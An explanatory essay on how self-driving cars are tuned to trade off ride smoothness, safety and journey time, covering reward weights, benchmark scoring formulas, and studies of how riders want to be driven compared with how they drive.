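# Whose preferences a self-driving car follows when it trades off smoothness, safety and efficiency

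## What does it mean to tune a self-driving car to its rider?

Tuning a self-driving car to its rider, the person it carries, means changing how much weight it gives to a smooth ride, safety and a short journey relative to each other. (A driver, by contrast, is someone who must supervise the car and is legally responsible for it.) A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates without a person at the controls. Several times a second, its software chooses the next movement using sensor readings of the road and everything moving on it. Two cars can make the same trip to the airport safely but with different driving styles. One might dart into gaps and brake late, while the other hangs back and arrives ten minutes later. Engineers can now train one car to offer many styles and then fit it to its rider.

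Before software can trade smoothness against time, somebody has to turn both into numbers.

### Turning a ride into numbers

Smoothness depends mostly on acceleration and jerk. Acceleration is the rate at which speed or direction changes, in metres per second squared. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a rider feels it when the car brakes suddenly. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) subtract a small penalty for every tenth of a second in which acceleration exceeds 3 metres per second squared, about three tenths of gravity. A whole trip at 2.9 would therefore incur no penalty. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) instead penalise jerk in proportion to its size, along with sudden changes in steering, throttle and speed.

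Neither formula accounts for a passenger's fear. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a passenger whose driver brakes later than the passenger would like, so for a moment the passenger cannot tell whether the driver has seen the hazard. The stop may be safe and even fairly smooth, but the ride is still unpleasant. There is no agreed standard for this kind of comfort. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) reports that the nearest industry standard concerns vibration reaching the spine, and that nine of the driving systems it reviewed had no comfort term.

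The crudest safety score subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the car hits something. A scrape at walking pace then gets the same penalty as running someone down, so some designers make the penalty grow with speed. Counting collisions also scores a near miss the same as passing at a safe distance. Time to collision distinguishes the two by measuring the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both held their present speed and course. A car 20 metres behind a slower one, and closing at 5 metres per second, has a time to collision of four seconds. Designers use their judgement to pick a threshold, then penalise every moment spent below it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for learned driving, varies the threshold between zero and ten seconds from one simulated vehicle to the next in training.

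Efficiency usually means progress, measured by time elapsed, speed, or distance covered along the route. The route matters because a car rewarded for speed alone can earn that reward while driving away from its destination. Some researchers also use "efficiency" to mean saving energy, which can conflict with making progress. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) score a truck separately on time and electricity in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*.

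The measurements also overlap. A penalty for hard braking makes the ride smoother, and it also discourages the emergency stop.

### One score out of several

The reward function is the formula that scores driving, and the system trains to maximise it. Designers commonly build it as a weighted sum, which Abouelazm and colleagues write with a separate term for traffic rules:

reward = w(safety) × r(safety) + w(progress) × r(progress) + w(comfort) × r(comfort) + w(rules) × r(rules)

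Each r is a measurement of the kind above. Each w is a weight, a number that says how much the measurement counts. (Some designers rank the objectives instead, so that comfort matters only among manoeuvres that already pass a safety threshold. That removes the weights, but somebody must then choose the thresholds.)

Take a car joining a motorway, with made-up numbers. It can merge briskly into a small gap, or wait for a larger one and merge gently. The gentle merge takes 8 seconds longer. The brisk merge causes 4 units of discomfort against 1 for the gentle merge, and 2 units of risk against 1. It is easier here to add up costs than rewards, so the lower total is better:

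cost = w(time) × extra time + w(discomfort) × discomfort + w(risk) × risk

Suppose one rider's weights are 1, 1 and 1. The brisk merge has a penalty of 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 and the gentle merge has a penalty of 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, so the car merges briskly. A more cautious rider has weights of 0.3, 1 and 2. The brisk merge then has a penalty of 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 and the gentle merge has a penalty of 2.4 + 1 + 2 = 5.4, so the car waits and merges gently.

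An engineer then switches to recording time in minutes but leaves the first rider's weights unchanged. Eight seconds becomes 0.13 minutes, so the gentle merge now has a penalty of about 2.1, compared with 6 for the brisk one, and the car waits for this rider too.

| | Cost with weights 1, 1, 1 (time in seconds) | Cost with weights 0.3, 1, 2 (time in seconds) | Cost with weights 1, 1, 1 (time in minutes) |
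|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk merge | **6** | 8 | **6** → loses |
| Gentle merge | 10 | **5.4** | **2.1** |

The first rider's preferences have not changed, but the engineer would have to raise the time weight from 1 to 60 to get the old behaviour back.

The weights are exchange rates, so they mean nothing without their units. Even equal weights depend on a choice by the engineers. With time in seconds, they make one second count as much as one unit of discomfort, and the engineers decided how big that unit is. Only the ratios matter, so multiplying all three weights by ten leaves every choice the same. Behaviour also doesn't change in proportion to a weight. With the discomfort and risk weights at 1, the car's choice at the merge switches at a time weight of 0.5 per second, and going from 0.6 to 6 changes nothing at this junction. Sisask and colleagues saw a similar plateau in simulation. Vehicles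 with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty beyond a quarter of its maximum made no visible difference.

To choose weights, all eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. When Knox and colleagues checked nine published reward functions, they found that seven gave a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking space.

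One remedy is to express every objective in money. Pathare and colleagues do this for their truck, with a wage for each second, a price for each kilowatt-hour and a cost for a collision. The US Department of Transportation even prices small reductions in the risk of death, using a value of a statistical life that it set at $11.6 million in 2020. Pricing everything in money makes the trade-offs explicit, but it doesn't settle how much avoiding a jolt is worth, or to whom.

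Weighted sums can also rule out a compromise that a rider might reasonably want. Suppose the example also included a middling merge, with 4.5 extra seconds, 2.8 units of discomfort and 1.6 of risk. It is quicker than the gentle merge, and smoother and safer than the brisk one. But no set of positive weights will select it, because it is slightly worse on every measure than the average of the other two, so one of those two always has a lower total.

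### Training for many riders

A policy is the learned rule that turns what the car observes into steering, braking and acceleration. Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error, here mostly in simulation. The policy drives the car, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score over a trip. Training with one set of reward weights produces only one driving style.

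Engineers train the system on many tasks so that it learns many driving styles. A task is one reward function in a given driving environment, so each set of weights, w, defines a separate task and represents one kind of rider. The task distribution, p(w), determines which weights appear in training and how often. Suppose engineers fix the weights on discomfort and risk at 1 and draw the weight on time from between 0.6 and 1.5. Every simulated rider then does best with the brisk merge, so even if the system trains on thousands of riders, none of them would rather wait.

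The simplest way to serve all these tasks is to feed the weights to the policy as an input, alongside the camera images and the speed. Surmann and colleagues trained such a policy in a driving simulator, drawing new weights at random for each episode. In one right turn, the policy averaged about 2 metres per second with all the weight on comfort, and peaked at about 4.1 with all the weight on speed. Over many episodes, a higher comfort weight reliably lowered both speed and jerk. However, the policy still drove poorly, completing 57% of the route on average across the test scenarios. The simulated policy in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) is far more robust and also takes its weights as an input, so its style can change without retraining.

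All this assumes that somebody can supply the weights. Where nobody can, the system has to work them out, and this is the territory of meta-reinforcement learning: training on many tasks so that the system can adapt to a new one from little data. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe two nested loops. Applied to riders, the outer loop draws weights from p(w) and keeps them hidden from the policy. In the inner loop, the policy drives for a while, receives scores and adapts to them. The outer loop then improves the way the inner loop adapts. In symbols, it looks for the settings θ that maximise

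J(θ) = average, over w drawn from p(w), of the reward earned while adapting to w

Some versions leave the first few trips out of the total, treating them as practice. Because J is an average over p(w), a kind of rider who appears once in a thousand draws contributes about a thousandth of it, so a system can serve that rider badly and still score well. Beck and colleagues also note that fast adaptation requires much more training data and may lead to worse results on tasks unlike the training ones.

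Simulation has a convenience that real roads lack. The simulated car receives a score after each step, and the scores gradually give the hidden weights away. A real rider produces no such stream of numbers. The car can measure its own jerk precisely, but how much the jerk mattered is in the rider's head, so the system needs queries. A query is one request for a rider's judgement, such as a rating or a choice between two manoeuvres. If a rider chooses the gentle merge over the brisk one, and chooses consistently with some set of weights, then

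8 × w(time) < 3 × w(discomfort) + w(risk)

That rules out the first rider's weights (8 is not less than 4). The cautious rider's weights remain possible (2.4 is less than 5), but so do infinitely many others, and narrowing them down takes more queries.

### Training and use

Training determines the range of driving styles a car can offer. Afterwards, someone chooses or infers one rider's weights for smoothness, safety and efficiency within that range. Separating these steps hardly matters if the weights are known beforehand and will not change, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends methods that produce a single policy in that case. If the weights are unknown or liable to change, it recommends methods that prepare several policies and leave the selection until later. Riders clearly fall into this second category, since the same person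 may want a fast ride to the station and a slow one home.

A car that can drive in many styles may still not let its rider choose one. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy with randomly drawn reward weights because a varied population of simulated vehicles makes the policy more robust. When they use the trained policy, they fix the weights at one "careful-driver" setting.

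Regret measures how much worse a system does for a rider than the best possible system would. If the car merges briskly with the cautious rider aboard, the cost to that rider is 8 when it could have been 5.4, so the regret is 2.6. Regret can come from either stage. The training range may not have included this rider, or it may have included them and the car settled on the wrong weights.

Tuning a car to its rider involves four decisions, which different people may make. The first is the range of tasks used in training, including whether any involve a rider who would wait for a larger gap before merging, and how often. The second is how to ask riders what they prefer, since a slider marked "comfort", a choice between two merges and a star rating after the trip may each yield different weights for the same person. The third is how to handle disagreement, because a hurried rider and a cautious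 one may share the car, which can merge only once. The fourth is how to limit riders' choices, because part of the risk in a brisk merge falls on people in the next lane, who have not set any weights. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) lets the weights for comfort and speed vary but fixes those for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable road. A safety floor goes further by setting a minimum standard of safety that no rider's weights can lower.

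## Who decides which trade-offs the car is trained to offer?

Engineers mostly decide which trade-offs the car is trained to offer, and they usually choose the range for reasons that have little to do with riders. One example is a self-play project at the University of Tartu in Estonia, for which Sisask and colleagues list every range they used. In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the vehicles in a simulation, so the policy learns by interacting with copies of itself. Each training episode puts 32 vehicles into a 200-metre square of Tartu's real street map. Each vehicle gets a string of waypoints, on average five seconds apart at the speed limit, and most of its reward weights are random.

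| Event | Reward or penalty | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | Same for every vehicle |
| Hitting another vehicle | −weight × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road | −weight × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red light | −weight | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating or cornering above 3 m/s² | −weight, every 0.1 seconds | 0 to 0.01 |
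| Keeping to the lane centre | Small reward or penalty, every 0.1 seconds | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Pointing along the road | Small reward or penalty, every 0.1 seconds | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moving forward at 2.5 m/s or more | Up to +0.00025, every 0.1 seconds | Same for every vehicle |

### Ranges built for traffic

Like Rowe and colleagues, Sisask and colleagues randomised the weights to get varied traffic and a more robust policy. They wanted some vehicles to avoid collisions above all else and others to mostly ignore them. The ranges were not meant to represent riders, and calculations at both ends of the ranges support this.

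At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), a vehicle with a collision weight of 0.1 receives a penalty of 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2 for hitting another car and a reward of 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. On these two terms alone, a crash that gets it to a waypoint yields a net reward. The same is true for any collision weight below 0.125, which covers about one vehicle in eight. Vehicles with a weight below 0.5 also keep driving after a collision. No taxi firm has customers with these preferences, but vehicles that follow them are useful as traffic.

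The random weights changed how vehicles behaved. Pairs in which both collision weights were below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. One vehicle with a low collision weight was enough to make a collision more likely, and the other vehicle's weight made little difference. Fewer than a fifth of pairs contained a vehicle with a weight below 0.1, but 49% of collisions involved one.

The range of trade-offs is limited at the comfort end. The highest comfort weight subtracts 0.01 for each tenth of a second of harsh acceleration, and reaching a waypoint adds 0.25. Even at this weight, the vehicle therefore earns more reward by accelerating harshly for up to 2.5 seconds if that secures a waypoint it would otherwise miss. With a mid-range weight of 0.005, the limit is 5 seconds, which is the length of an average leg. These figures ignore the small lane-keeping terms and discounting,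 which makes later rewards count for less. The penalty also doesn't increase as harsh acceleration becomes more severe. The simulated tyres always grip up to at least 6.9 metres per second squared, and cornering at that limit receives the same penalty as cornering at 3.1.

A rider who gets carsick might rather miss the turn and go round the block than accept even one second of this. To match that preference, the car would need a comfort weight above 0.025, which is two and a half times the top of the range.

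Sisask and colleagues also randomise the weights only during training. When they test the policy, they set the weights to their maximum, except for the preference for driving left or right of the lane centre, which they set to zero. The car they test therefore already gives comfort as much weight as the range allows, and the 2.5 seconds apply to it too.

Raising the upper limit would take one line of code, but engineers have a practical reason to give comfort little weight. *CaRL* (2025), a paper on a driving system trained with reinforcement learning, reports that early in training a policy can settle on not driving at all, because standing still gets the best possible marks for comfort, speed and time to collision.

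The Tartu project took its approach from Gigaflow, the simulator in which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. In Gigaflow, one policy controls vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. According to *SHRED* (2026), a later self-play system, the variety among them comes mainly from the policy's inputs. This approach made the policy very robust. Sisask and colleagues cite more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents for Gigaflow, and their own policies fall well short of it on the same benchmarks. The engineers therefore had a good reason for their ranges, but it did not involve passengers.

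Gigaflow's designers call its reward function minimalistic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count nine individually tuned terms in it and consider this kind of tuning brittle and labour-intensive. Eugene Vinitsky worked on both projects. The 2026 paper's reward function gives only plus 1 for reaching the destination and minus 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. To keep the policy from picking up strange habits, the team penalises it for straying from a second policy that imitates recorded human driving. With 30 minutes of recordings, the rate of at-fault collisions among replayed human traffic fell from 2.1% to 0.7%.

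This removes the comfort and efficiency weights, but the policy still makes a trade-off between the two, which it copies from whoever was driving during those 30 minutes. Cornelisse and colleagues took the recordings from the self-driving car in each scene of a dataset published by Waymo, the robotaxi company, because that car usually has the best-quality track. They also chose how heavily to penalise the policy for straying from the recorded driving, and none of this required input from passengers.

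### What a rider can adjust

Some systems give riders a say. In the policy that Surmann and colleagues trained, the rider sets weights for comfort, speed, fuel efficiency and aggressiveness. In training, the four weights always add up to one, so more of one means less of the others. The rider can't change the core driving reward, which covers collisions, leaving the road, drifting out of lane and following the route.

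Some matters of taste ended up in the core, so the split between competence and taste is less clean than it looks. The core penalises quick steering and abrupt throttle, which gives every rider a little smoothness whether they want it or not. It also penalises unnecessary idling and, on a clear road, rewards the car for staying close to a target speed based on the speed limit. The car still earns this reward when a rider sets the speed weight to zero.

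Riders also can't adjust the parts of a style separately. Surmann and colleagues fixed how much jerk, steering and the other components count within the comfort score, so a rider can turn comfort as a whole up or down but cannot tell the car that swerving bothers them more than braking. "Aggressiveness" is an option because the designers decided to reward hard acceleration and fast turning for their own sake, as something a rider might enjoy.

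The policy was tested with 540 sets of weights chosen to cover the whole range. This is a good way to check whether the controls work at every setting, but finding out whether any setting suits a particular person would require testing with people.

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets riders instruct the car in ordinary language, such as "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work". Instructions like these are translated into weights during training, so the car does not work out new weights when a rider speaks. The researchers prepared nine instructions for each of twenty driving situations, in a conservative, neutral or aggressive style. A large language model was given each instruction with a description of the situation and proposed weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, within upper limits the researchers had set for each style. Experts reviewed the proposals, and the policy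 then trained on the resulting reward functions, with the instruction as one of its inputs.

The instruction changes both the weights and the threshold for what counts as safe. The safety term rewards the car when the time to collision is above that threshold. Suppose the threshold is four seconds when a tired rider asks for a conservative style and two when a late rider asks for an aggressive one (made-up numbers). A time to collision of three seconds is then unsafe for the first rider but safe for the second. The safety weight could be the same for both, so a rider who looked only at the weights would miss the change.

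Wang and colleagues tested the result on Bench2Drive, a set of difficult situations in a driving simulator, and ended each route at the first collision. With aggressive instructions, the car averaged 7.7 metres per second and succeeded on 67% of routes. With conservative ones, it averaged 6.2 and succeeded on 72%. When they fixed the weights and let only the thresholds vary, the two styles drove at nearly the same speed, 7.9 and 7.8 metres per second, so the weights account for most of the difference in speed. A rider who says "I'm late" therefore gets a faster car that succeeds on fewer routes, a trade-off set by the researchers, the language model and the reviewing experts.

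*Drive My Way* also tries to learn people's long-term habits. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire and drove the twenty situations in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. That is more evidence about individuals than most projects collect, although how people drive may differ from how they like to be driven. Wang and colleagues then compared their system with Surmann and colleagues' four-weight method, deriving the weights from each person's driving. For the four people they report in detail, their system's driving fell into the right cluster of driving styles 83% to 92% of the time, compared with 25% to 58% for the four-weight method. They ran both methods themselves, so the comparison deserves some caution, but it suggests that a few weights miss much of what distinguishes one person's driving from another's.

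*Drive As You Like* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) offers less choice because a language model sorts each request into one of four presets (base, aggressive, conservative and comfortable), much like the sport and comfort modes in cars already on sale. Three of the presets have their own fixed weights for speed, acceleration, jerk and following distance. The language models tested picked the expected preset for about 97% of 1,000 requests, but the test allowed only those four answers. A rider who is late and has a carsick child in the back will get a single preset that doesn't meet both needs. Fan and colleagues say that tying a driving style to a single label oversimplifies it.

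### Other drivers' preferences

Training tasks can also vary without reflecting any difference in what riders want. Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026), in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, simulate a car joining a motorway among eight others. Each car's reward has one term for holding 15 metres per second, one for gentle acceleration and two for keeping clear of other cars. They create different tasks by changing the weight the eight surrounding cars give to holding their speed. The merging car's own weight on speed stays fixed, so the tasks differ in their mix of pushy and patient traffic but all assume the same kind of rider.

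The system learns to adapt well to the traffic. Yan and colleagues ran 5,000 test merges and compared it with a policy that had first trained on a different task, then adapted in the same way.

| | After meta-learning | After ordinary pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 5,000 merges | 0 | 6 |
| Average closest distance to another car (m) | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| Average speed (m/s) | 12.2 | 11.5 |
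| Average acceleration, ignoring sign (m/s²) | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Average jerk, ignoring sign (m/s³) | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The car became safer and faster, and its jerk rose more than fivefold. Jerk clearly rose, but the exact increase is slightly uncertain because the figure for jerk after meta-learning (0.6424) is identical to the one for acceleration after pretraining, and one of them may be a misprint. Yan and colleagues write that the gains may have made the ride less comfortable.

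The reward function probably explains this. It penalises acceleration but not jerk, so a car can keep its acceleration low but change it constantly without penalty. A policy that Yan and colleagues optimised directly for each test task also had about twice the jerk of the pretrained one. They note that other weights could vary between tasks too. If they had included a jerk term and varied its weight for the merging car, the system could have learned to merge for a rider who dislikes jerk.

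### The people who write the benchmarks

Researchers compare driving systems on shared benchmarks, which reduce many simulated drives to one score. A benchmark's designers therefore also have to decide how much safety, progress and comfort count, and their choice affects everyone who competes on it.

One of the best known is nuPlan. As *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) sets out, its score for each simulated drive has two parts. The first is a set of multipliers, which reduce the score for causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, entering oncoming lanes or making too little progress. The second is a weighted average:

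(5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

NAVSIM, a benchmark built from a filtered version of nuPlan's data, works in a similar way. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives its first formula as a pair of multipliers, for collisions and for staying on the drivable area, times

(5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

*FlowR2A* (2026) compares the first version with the second, which adds lane keeping and replaces the single comfort test with two. One checks the planned movement together with the previous 1.5 seconds of driving, and the other checks whether the car's plans stay consistent from one moment to the next.

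| | Weight on progress | Weight on comfort | Comfort's share of the average | Loss of progress that costs as much as failing comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 5 | 2 | 12.5% | 40% |
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 5 | 2 | 16.7% | 40% |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 5 | 4 (two tests) | 25% | 80% |

The last column shows how much progress a car would have to give up to lose as much of its score as it does by failing on comfort. In the first version of NAVSIM, a car that fails the comfort test loses 2/12 of its score, the same as a car that gives up 40% of its progress (0.4 × 5/12). In the second version, failing both comfort tests lowers the score as much as giving up 80%. The benchmark's designers doubled the weight of comfort relative to progress when they changed the formula. Riders may or may not agree with either weighting.

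Developers can use these weights to train the car. One version of *CaRL* copies the nuPlan benchmark's 5:5:4:2 ratio into its training reward to get the highest possible score. Its designers did not need to consider what riders want, because the benchmark had already set the ratio.

Bench2Drive's comfort test, borrowed from nuPlan, uses limits fitted to human driving, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). At each moment the test checks acceleration, turning and jerk, and the moment counts as comfortable only if every measurement is within its limits. These limits may be too loose for passengers because, unlike the driver, a passenger looking at a phone doesn't know when the car is about to brake. The test also gives a ride just inside the limits the same score as a very gentle one.

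A car can get rougher without losing many points. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examines a planner called Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning. On nuPlan with traffic that doesn't react to the car, its progress score rose from 0.908 to 0.923 after training, and its compliance with speed limits also improved. Its peak jerk increased too, but its comfort score only went from 0.999 to 0.997, a change too small to distinguish from noise. Nearly every drive already passes on comfort, so the score provides little information.

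On Bench2Drive, by contrast, systems that drove better tended to score worse on comfort, because many of the benchmark's situations call for a hard brake or a sharp swerve. The correlation across twenty published systems was −0.73, and one of the weakest had the highest comfort score. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* concludes that the comfort score is useless for ranking systems there and leaves it out of its main comparisons. That is reasonable for emergencies, but it also means those rankings don't reward a smoother ride.

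Benchmarks also affect which driving styles look like mistakes. When Fan and colleagues directly rewarded conservative driving, average speed fell from 5.0 to 4.1 metres per second over twenty rounds of training, and the nuPlan score fell from 93 to 62. They interpret the lower score as damage to the car's planning, but some of the drop must come from slower driving. If progress fell by 19%, in line with speed, the progress term alone would lower the score by about 6 points (0.19 × 5/16 of the score), and a rider who wanted a slow trip would not count that as a fault.

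But 6 points is far less than 31. A milder reward lowered speed by under 2% but still lowered the score by 15 points, so Fan and colleagues are probably right that training did real damage. Even a perfectly executed cautious style would lose a few points, though, which gives a team competing for first place a reason to drop it.

### The people who rate the driving

Instead of choosing weights, designers can show people some driving and ask them to rate it. Waymo does this in a dataset of rare situations. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *WOD-E2E* that NAVSIM gives progress and comfort too much weight in emergencies. A car avoiding a falling scooter should brake as hard as it needs to, and it may be right to put a wheel off the road, which NAVSIM penalises heavily.

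The rater feedback score replaces older measures that compared a driving system's path with the single path the recorded car had taken. At chosen moments in each recording, expert labellers rate three possible paths for the next five seconds, each on a scale from 0 (the worst driving) to 10 (the best). At least one of the three has to score above 6. The driving system then proposes its own path, and its score depends on how close that path comes to the ones the labellers rated. Unlike the older measures, this allows for more than one good answer.

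*NoRD* (2026), a driving system tested on this dataset, describes the three paths as "varying driving preferences", but the labellers were rating the quality of driving, not describing three kinds of rider. If one path brakes hard and another swerves gently, each score from 0 to 10 depends on how the labeller weighs safety, comfort and progress against each other, and nobody can recover that weighting from the score. Two labellers might both give a path a 7, one because it is safe but rough and the other because it is smooth but slow. Labellers also don't feel the braking when they rate a path.

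The choice of which driving scenes to label also matters. Xu and colleagues searched millions of miles of driving for scenes that make up less than 0.03% of it, such as a flock of birds on the road. Software using rules and language models picked out candidate scenes, and people then discarded about 70% of them. The labels are good evidence of what experienced judges consider sensible in a crisis, but they contain almost nothing about the rest of driving, where a rider's taste for gentle merges or quick starts would show.

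According to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), the benchmark's overall score is the mean of eleven scores, one for each category of situation. This gives cut-ins, construction zones and cyclists equal weight, however often a given rider meets them. A motorway commuter and someone who only crosses the city centre would need averages with different weights.

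## Do riders know how they want to be driven?

Riders can judge a ride they have just had fairly clearly, but they are poor at predicting what they will like, and many cannot recognise their own driving. This matters because the most obvious way to learn how a rider weighs smoothness, safety and efficiency is to copy how they drive, and most of the evidence suggests that they would find the resulting ride too rough.

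In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017), 15 students drove a simulated route using a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. At a second session, the simulator drove them along parts of the route in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers did not tell the students that their own driving was included, and they changed the scenery and smoothed out the steering so that nobody would recognise it. They scored each style for defensiveness by averaging measures such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed through a turn.

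On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. If they had no such preference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 80 tries. They also believed that the style they preferred was their own. On each of four driving tasks, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, and the defensiveness of the two had a correlation of 0.86. The correlation between the style they took for their own and their real one was only 0.40. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% picked the wrong recording. (Guessing among four would be wrong 75% of the time, so they did know something.)

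The result is less solid than its fame suggests. Six of the 15 students never preferred a style different from their own, and the statistical test treated about 60 choices as independent even though they came from only 15 people. The preference also depended on the situation. When a slowing car forced a lane change, the students on average chose a style more aggressive than their own. One student, watching a recording of their own driving, complained that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

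The 0.86 also has two possible explanations. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the students may have liked a ride first and then claimed it as their own, since people tend to think well of their own driving. If the first explanation is right, a car could learn a lot by asking riders how they drive, but if the second is right, their answers would reveal little until they had been for a ride.

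### Gentler than their own, mostly

*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a moving simulator, whereas Basu and colleagues used a stationary one in which nobody could feel the braking. The researchers focused on steering, specifically how much the car cuts corners and whether it moves over for oncoming trucks. Each participant rode along a simulated German country road, in dry weather and in rain, with four steering styles: passive, sporty, holding the centre of the lane, and a replay of their own steering. The average comfort ratings out of 10 were 8.4 for the passive style, 7.9 for the lane-centred style, 7.1 for participants' own steering and 5.8 for the sporty style.

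Oncoming trucks made people less relaxed in every driving style except the passive one, in which the car shifts about 20 centimetres away from a truck as it passes. Only 15% of participants clearly noticed that the styles differed in how they reacted to traffic, so riders might benefit from this behaviour without ever thinking to ask for it.

Two things may have skewed these scores in opposite directions. Motion sickness forced ten of the 42 people who started to stop. They presumably care about a smooth ride more than most, so leaving them out would, if anything, make the passive style look less popular than it is. But a replay also includes a person's steering mistakes in an unfamiliar machine, so the low score for people's own driving may partly reflect their skill.

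Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) studied this question on a real motorway near Stuttgart in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*. Their 42 participants, all Mercedes-Benz employees, drove normally on the way out, then drove back the way they would like an automated car to drive. The researchers scored both legs on speed, following distance and speeding, from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive). The average scores barely differed, at 0.38 on the way out and 0.36 on the way back.

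The employees then rode the route as passengers in a car that averaged 0.18, while a safety driver at the wheel supervised the driver-assistance system. Afterwards, 26 of the 42 chose this car's style as one they would want. Many had therefore picked a much gentler style than the one they had demonstrated, so even a deliberate demonstration poorly predicted what they would choose as riders.

Other results from the same motorway fit less well with Basu and colleagues' findings. Employees whose own driving resembled the car's rated its comfort at 2.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, while those who drove more aggressively rated it at 1.83. This is only weak evidence for copying people's driving, because everyone rode in the same cautious car. The comparison cannot show whether riders like a style similar to their own or cautious people like cautious cars. The underlying correlation was also tiny,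 at 0.09.

The employees also seemed to know themselves better than the students did, because how they rated their driving on a scale from calm to sporty matched the measurements fairly well. That is an easier test, since a person can know that they drive on the sporty side without being able to recognize their own lane change among others.

In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), fourteen participants drove a moving simulator, then adjusted an automated car's driving style from a screen on the dashboard. With their settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept nearer the middle of the lane and left larger gaps. The participants probably did not choose all of these differences, because a computer holds the lane centre and applies the accelerator more steadily than most people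 do, whatever the settings.

Shah and colleagues also write that users can settle on stable preferences, but they base this claim on earlier studies, including one by their own group in 2019. The new experiment did not test whether people would choose the same settings on a return visit.

*How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (Peng, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 27 people over 60 after a 20-minute ride around Delft. They rode in what looked like a self-driving van, but a trained person was driving behind a screen. The riders mostly praised the smooth, cautious driving. Eleven talked about adapting to the van, and one said he had adjusted to its style immediately. From this, Peng and colleagues suggest that a great deal of personalisation "might be unnecessary".

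The interviews don't support so strong a conclusion, because the riders experienced only one driving style, a gentle one. Two riders said they would want a relaxed ride on holiday and a faster one when late. Peng and colleagues also describe a 2018 study by Hartwich and colleagues in which people aged 65 to 84 were more comfortable with a style faster than their own. Driving more defensively than the rider is therefore a bad rule for people who already drive slowly.

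Taken together, these studies make it likely that most people, on an early ride in an automated car, want it to drive more gently than they do. They are weaker evidence about ordinary travel, partly because the participants had no reason to hurry. The experiments can therefore show how much people dislike a jolt but not how much time they would give up to avoid it, and a rider's weights depend on that trade-off. The participants were also new to being driven by a machine and had little to do except judge it. Haselberger and colleagues expect that people may accept sportier driving as they come to trust the technology, but none of these experiments followed riders for long enough to test this.

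### Copying a person, then adjusting the copy

If people's own driving is informative but usually too rough, a car could start from their style and adjust it. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this. A person drives for about ten minutes on a simulated two-lane highway. A neural network condenses their style into three numbers and uses them to predict what speed they would hold, what gap they would leave and when they would change lanes. Conventional control software carries out these choices within safety limits.

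The researchers trained the network on 30 people, who also filled in a questionnaire about aggressive driving. The network represents each person with three numbers, and it could then learn which direction in that three-number space corresponds to aggression. Moving a person's numbers along that direction makes their simulated driving more aggressive or more cautious but mostly preserves other habits, such as how long they stay in the left lane.

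The system successfully copied the driving of 24 new people, matching average speed with 94% accuracy and the number of lane changes with 81%. But more than 20% of them preferred the more aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the more cautious one.

This supports Basu and colleagues' main point, that a good copy is often not what the rider wants, but it contradicts the idea that riders always want something more cautious. Making every copy a little more defensive would be wrong for at least a fifth of Schrum and colleagues' riders. The results may differ because the studies tested different driving situations. MAVERIC drove on an open highway in light traffic, where being aggressive mostly means going faster. Basu and colleagues found their clearest effects at a traffic light and in a lane change with another car approaching fast from behind.

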